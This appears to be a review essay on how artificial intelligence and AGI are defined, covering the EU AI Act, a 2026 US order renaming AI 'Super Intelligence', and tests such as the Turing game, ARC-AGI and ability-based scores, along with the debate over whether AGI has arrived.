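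Villalobos-Quesada applied all seven elements to a real system, a logistic regression that estimates the probability of various rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire about symptoms. Researchers chose the questions, and a program derived the weights from data. The weights then stay fixed. Four elements were plainly present (machine, objectives, outputs and influence), but they would also be present in tax software. Autonomy and inference were present while the researchers built the system, but slight or absent when a patient used it. Villalobos-Quesada reached no firm conclusion, because neither the legislators nor the Commission explains how to weigh the building phase against the use phase.

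The analysis gives some weight to whether a person could do the deployed system's arithmetic by hand. This cannot be decisive, since a person with enough time and paper could also work through a language model's calculations, much as Searle imagined in the Chinese room. The Commission partly addresses the two phases by stating that an element need not persist throughout a system's life. If inference during the building phase is enough, both the bank's regression and the medical one meet the hardest requirement. This seems the better reading, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

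Uncertainty about the definition causes problems even before a court rules. Villalobos-Quesada reports that the author's research group has already seen over-cautious interpretations in practice, and cites a Dutch organization that recommends erring on the side of caution. Treating simple statistics as AI to be safe creates extra paperwork. Regulators in different countries may also interpret the definition differently, so that the same program is subject to legal duties in only some member states.

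The EU amended the Act in 2026. One change allows the Act's requirements to be limited where sector-specific law already imposes equivalent ones for AI. Villalobos-Quesada, writing after the amendments' adoption, still applies the original wording of the definition in Article 3(1). The paper notes that the definition remains important because sectoral rules may borrow obligations that the Act places on AI systems.

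### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The new term covers whatever the 2021 statute calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey also says in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that statutes, regulations and contracts already in force keep the old term.

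AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Under the order, the term applies to everything the statute covers, however modest. For example, the statute probably covers a regression that an agency fits to past data to forecast how many passport applications it will receive, because the regression is a machine-based system that makes predictions for an objective set by people. The agency would then have to call the regression Super Intelligence.

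The order's stated reason is that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. This is historically doubtful, because the Dartmouth proposers already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence and to study self-improvement. Many systems that the statute covers do far less than the proposers hoped for. The president also told reporters that the new term is "much more accurate", but a term that suggests superhuman ability is not a more accurate name for systems such as a passport forecast.

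Usage has been uneven. Giella found that a State Department page on a supply-chain initiative uses the new term once and then "AI" four times. He also found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Companies that work with both governments may have to use two names for the same product, and Dickey expects problems for organizations' AI governance programs.

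The order could also provide a rough test of Krafft and colleagues' claim that how people describe AI affects which systems they worry about. The new name suggests future machines, while the definition still covers those in use. Someone could compare agencies' reports from before and after September 2026 to see whether the agencies pay less attention to ordinary systems such as licence-plate readers. A drop might not be due to the name, because AI has changed so quickly that attention might have moved to the most advanced systems anyway.

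The definition may still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. Inside the Suits (2026), in *The government stops saying AI*, calculated the deadline as November 28. The draft can include changes to the statutory definition of AI, but only Congress can enact them. Representative Ted Lieu of California has predicted that Congress will reserve "SI" for the most advanced language models, at or near superhuman ability. "SI" would then cover only a few systems in statutes but every AI system in agencies' reports.

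## Definitions turned into tests

A law can define AI without measuring how well a system works, but anyone who claims that a machine has reached human-level intelligence needs a way to measure it. Researchers have turned several definitions into tests, and since 2025 AI systems have passed some of them. Some people think these tests were too weak to show that a system met the definitions, while others suspect their opponents of dropping a definition because a machine had met it.

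### Passing for a person

Turing's game applies a human standard to behaviour. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

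Jones and Bergen tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like a quiet 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang and usually replies in fewer than five words. For comparison, they also tested the older model GPT-4o and Weizenbaum's ELIZA. The table shows how often interrogators took each machine for the person.

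| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly more often than that, and so more often than they picked the real person. The persona doubled the rate at which they picked GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt because it did best in an earlier trial, but they then tested it on new people, so a lucky choice does not explain the result.

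They see little point in asking whether the model or the writer of the prompt deserves the credit, since a developer could train a model to behave this way without instructions. The persona also matters less if the standard is Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Interrogators were right in about 64% of games against GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt, so the forecast came true even without the persona, though some 25 years late.

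The interrogators may not have been looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from judging a witness human for not knowing something that any AI would know. The persona prompt therefore told the model that it lacked broad knowledge and should not pretend otherwise. The more a machine knows, the more it has to conceal to pass, much as Turing's imaginary player did better by getting a sum wrong. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures resemblance to people, not intelligence.

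Jones and Bergen deny that the models won through stylistic tricks alone, because each had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument is not fully convincing, because style was the most common kind of reason that interrogators gave for their verdicts, and a machine that types casually can beat a person who types carefully if interrogators judge by style. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a different test, arguing that the traditional one cannot reliably detect AGI.

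### Learning from little experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet turned his definition of intelligence as efficient learning into a formula. It compares the skill a system gains with what it already knew (its priors) and what it went through to gain it (its experience). For a single task, the measure is roughly

skill reached × difficulty of generalizing / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is an average over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose that two programs both reach a skill of 0.8 at a game, that the difficulty is 5, and that both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If the first needs 30 units of experience, it scores 0.8 × 5 / 40 = 0.1. If the second needs 790, it scores 0.8 × 5 / 800 = 0.005. The two play equally well, but the first is twenty times as intelligent by this measure.

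The real units come from algorithmic information theory, which Legg and Hutter also used, so nobody can calculate the values exactly. Chollet's ARC tasks are a practical substitute. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, which limits the value of practice. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

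The designers also checked that people could do the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition to solve them, gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the first version's private tasks. Each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC Prize's list of results.

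ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with unfamiliar games, comes closer to Chollet's definition because its score depends on how many actions the player uses, a rough measure of experience. The organizers set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organizers had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and they acknowledge that it did not.

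GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted set-up, which preserves its reasoning between requests, and 70.3% in the standard one, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize in a November 2026 newsletter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against mixing results from the two set-ups. The list of results shows 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but much of that increase came from the change of set-up.

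OpenAI complained in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard set-up was intentionally generic, whereas commercial developers adapt the surrounding software to each model. The adapted set-up is arguably closer to the human test, since people remember their own reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up too.

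Neither set-up measures priors. Both start counting actions at the first move, after the model has trained on an enormous amount of material. Chollet's formula would put that training in the denominator. The designers answer that the games require only basic knowledge, so extra knowledge should not help much. This is plausible for historical facts, but less so for practice at similar puzzles, which developers can generate in any quantity. Astra's result therefore shows that it now learns new games of this kind quickly, but not that it acquired that ability efficiently.

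*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same title as Chollet's paper, questions his definition. It accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it.

### Levels of AGI

Other researchers have tried to measure breadth by comparing machines with people across many tasks. In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues (2023) rate a system on how well it performs and on whether it handles one area or a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

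| Level | Performance | Example in a narrow area |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

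This scheme partly satisfies both Korf and McDermott, because it classes Deep Blue as virtuoso but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI and wrote that no system had reached Competent AGI, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also reports. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead says that Morris and colleagues denied that current systems had reached any level of AGI and called them competent only in narrow areas. They did rate the best models as competent at a few tasks, such as short essays, but placed them at the first level of AGI overall.

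The percentiles are precise, but the range of tasks is vague. Todd criticizes the phrase "a wide range" for this in *Do we already have AGI?* and prefers a 2025 definition that lists the abilities.

### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth ten points. An evaluator divides each ability into smaller ones and sets tasks for them. Reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and for picking up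 unstated rules from feedback.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

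Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so 57% is not the score of current systems. Models have improved a great deal since, notably on ARC tasks, which Hendrycks and colleagues count under reasoning.

The most striking result was the zero for storing new long-term memories. In a typical task, the model must recall an address that the user mentioned earlier the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide this weakness by letting models keep huge amounts of text in view, which substitutes working memory for long-term storage. The adapted ARC set-up might be another such substitute, since it preserves a model's reasoning outside the model.

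Adding up the points can also hide weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean because strength in one ability can make up for a total failure in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would reduce GPT-5's score from 57% to 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

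The standard is also higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that scoring 100% requires mastering everything tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees. A deaf mathematician could not reach 100%, though nobody would deny that such a person has general intelligence. The ten abilities also come from patterns in human scores, so they may not be the best way to divide up a machine's abilities.

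### Whether AGI already exists

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, one expert said no definition was stable enough to judge the claim against.

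DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" as one that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). In November 2026, according to Digg, Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, so he did not think it had clearly arrived.

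Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost nobody alive in 1911 would have passed, so this test compares a machine with the best of humanity, not an ordinary person. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

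In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether an AI can match most human experts in most intellectual work that people do on a computer. He judges Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" there because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature early in 2026, makes the fullest argument that AGI exists. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and remove demands that no individual person meets. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that they do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.

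They add that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour alone, and that machines should be judged the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers: conversation at the level of the Turing test, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. In their view, language models had already reached the first two tiers, and few people reach the third.

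Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin repeated the point of Block's machine, which counts against defining intelligence by behaviour, though Eddy Chen and colleagues can still use behaviour as evidence of it. Maudlin's other argument challenges that evidence. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but not after learning that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Knowing how engineers built a language model may likewise weaken the inference from its behaviour. But to show that the model's intelligence is an imitation, a critic would have to identify something that intelligence requires and the model lacks.

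Daniel Story pointed out that Eddy Chen and colleagues are inconsistent: they define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. The objection succeeds against their wording, though they could answer it by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require a system to form its own goals. The article's answer is that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions, which illustrates the view but does little to defend it.

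They also disagree with Chollet about efficiency. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of their skill, but Chollet separated skill from intelligence to distinguish between such players.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of real-world flexibility. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models remained confident. This is useful evidence that their judgement differs, though people can be overconfident too. The paper also plays down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but that argument is weaker now that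 AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

They also accuse Eddy Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they think originally meant robust competence in a wide range of environments. They cite Legg and Hutter for this, but the Legg-Hutter measure covers only performance, so it doesn't support the reply's other complaint, that behaviour is not enough. The term also had no single agreed meaning at first. Gubrud's 1997 paper described systems that could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is partly an economic standard.

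The table sets the stated definitions side by side.

| Definition of AGI | Source | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Does almost all human cognitive tasks, with allowance for the gaps individual people have | Eddy Chen and colleagues | Yes, by early 2026 |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Mollick | Almost (November 2026) |
| Does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Legg's minimal AGI | Probably before 2028 |
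| Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | ARC Prize | Not claimed for GPT-6 Astra |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis | Expected in two to three years |

The answers differ partly because they refer to different models and dates. But Eddy Chen and colleagues' definition is, if anything, more demanding as written than Legg's minimal AGI, and they, not Legg, thought machines had already met theirs. The disagreement must therefore also concern how many failures a system may have and still count as able to do a task, which none of the short definitions specifies.

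### Achievement and values

In *Defining intelligence*, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai (2024) give a reason to distrust high test scores, whichever definition a test is based on. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully. Psychologists distinguish it from achievement, which is what a person has learned through instruction. A French exam measures achievement, even though clever pupils may do better at it. Gignac and Szodorai argue that the usual ways of training and testing AI lead to artificial achievement or expertise instead of intelligence, because developers train systems on material similar to the tests.

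The criticism applies most to GPT-5's 57%, much of which came from knowledge, reading and mathematics, where a model can benefit from having seen similar questions. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, whose scored games are new to the player, and hardly at all to an open problem in mathematics, which has no existing answer to learn. But success in mathematics alone does not show that a model can handle novel goals in general.

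Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart make a different criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that definitions of AGI present social and political choices as technical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give speed at simple tasks as much weight as reasoning. They give no separate weight to caring for a child or getting on with colleagues, though they test some social understanding under other headings. They admit that other weights would be reasonable. A definition based on profitable work would omit other things, such as unpaid care.

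Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to take part in these choices. That would make them fairer but would not necessarily produce one definition, because the participants might value different abilities. The choices depend on values, but the results are not arbitrary, because once an evaluator has chosen the tasks and weights, it is a matter of fact whether a system can recall an address from earlier in the day.

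### Weak tests and abandoned definitions

Someone who dismisses a machine's success on a test may be rejecting the test or abandoning the definition behind it. One way to tell is to check whether the objection predates the success. Critics had warned since the 1960s that human judges are too easy to fool, and Block removed the judge from his version of Turing's test in 1981. People who discount GPT-4.5's success for that reason are not changing their standard. But someone who once agreed with Turing that passing his test would be sufficient evidence of thinking, and who now denies that GPT-4.5 thinks, has abandoned a definition.

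ARC Prize has changed its tests while keeping its definition. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it already described the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI. It is now planning harder tests, and notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The series could continue indefinitely, but the definition implies that the gap has closed, and the series can stop, once nobody can find a skill that people learn more efficiently than machines do.

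Definitions of AGI have also become less demanding when machines fell short of them. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that common definitions dropped physical tasks after it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. This is the opposite of the AI effect, because it moves the goal closer to what machines can do. Eddy Chen and colleagues complain that the goal also gets moved further away, as when industry leaders demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody expects of an individual person.

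Changes like these are easier to spot when researchers publish a detailed standard before any system meets it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. If a system scores 100% and critics then ask for an eleventh ability, they may have a good reason, but readers can see that the definition has changed.
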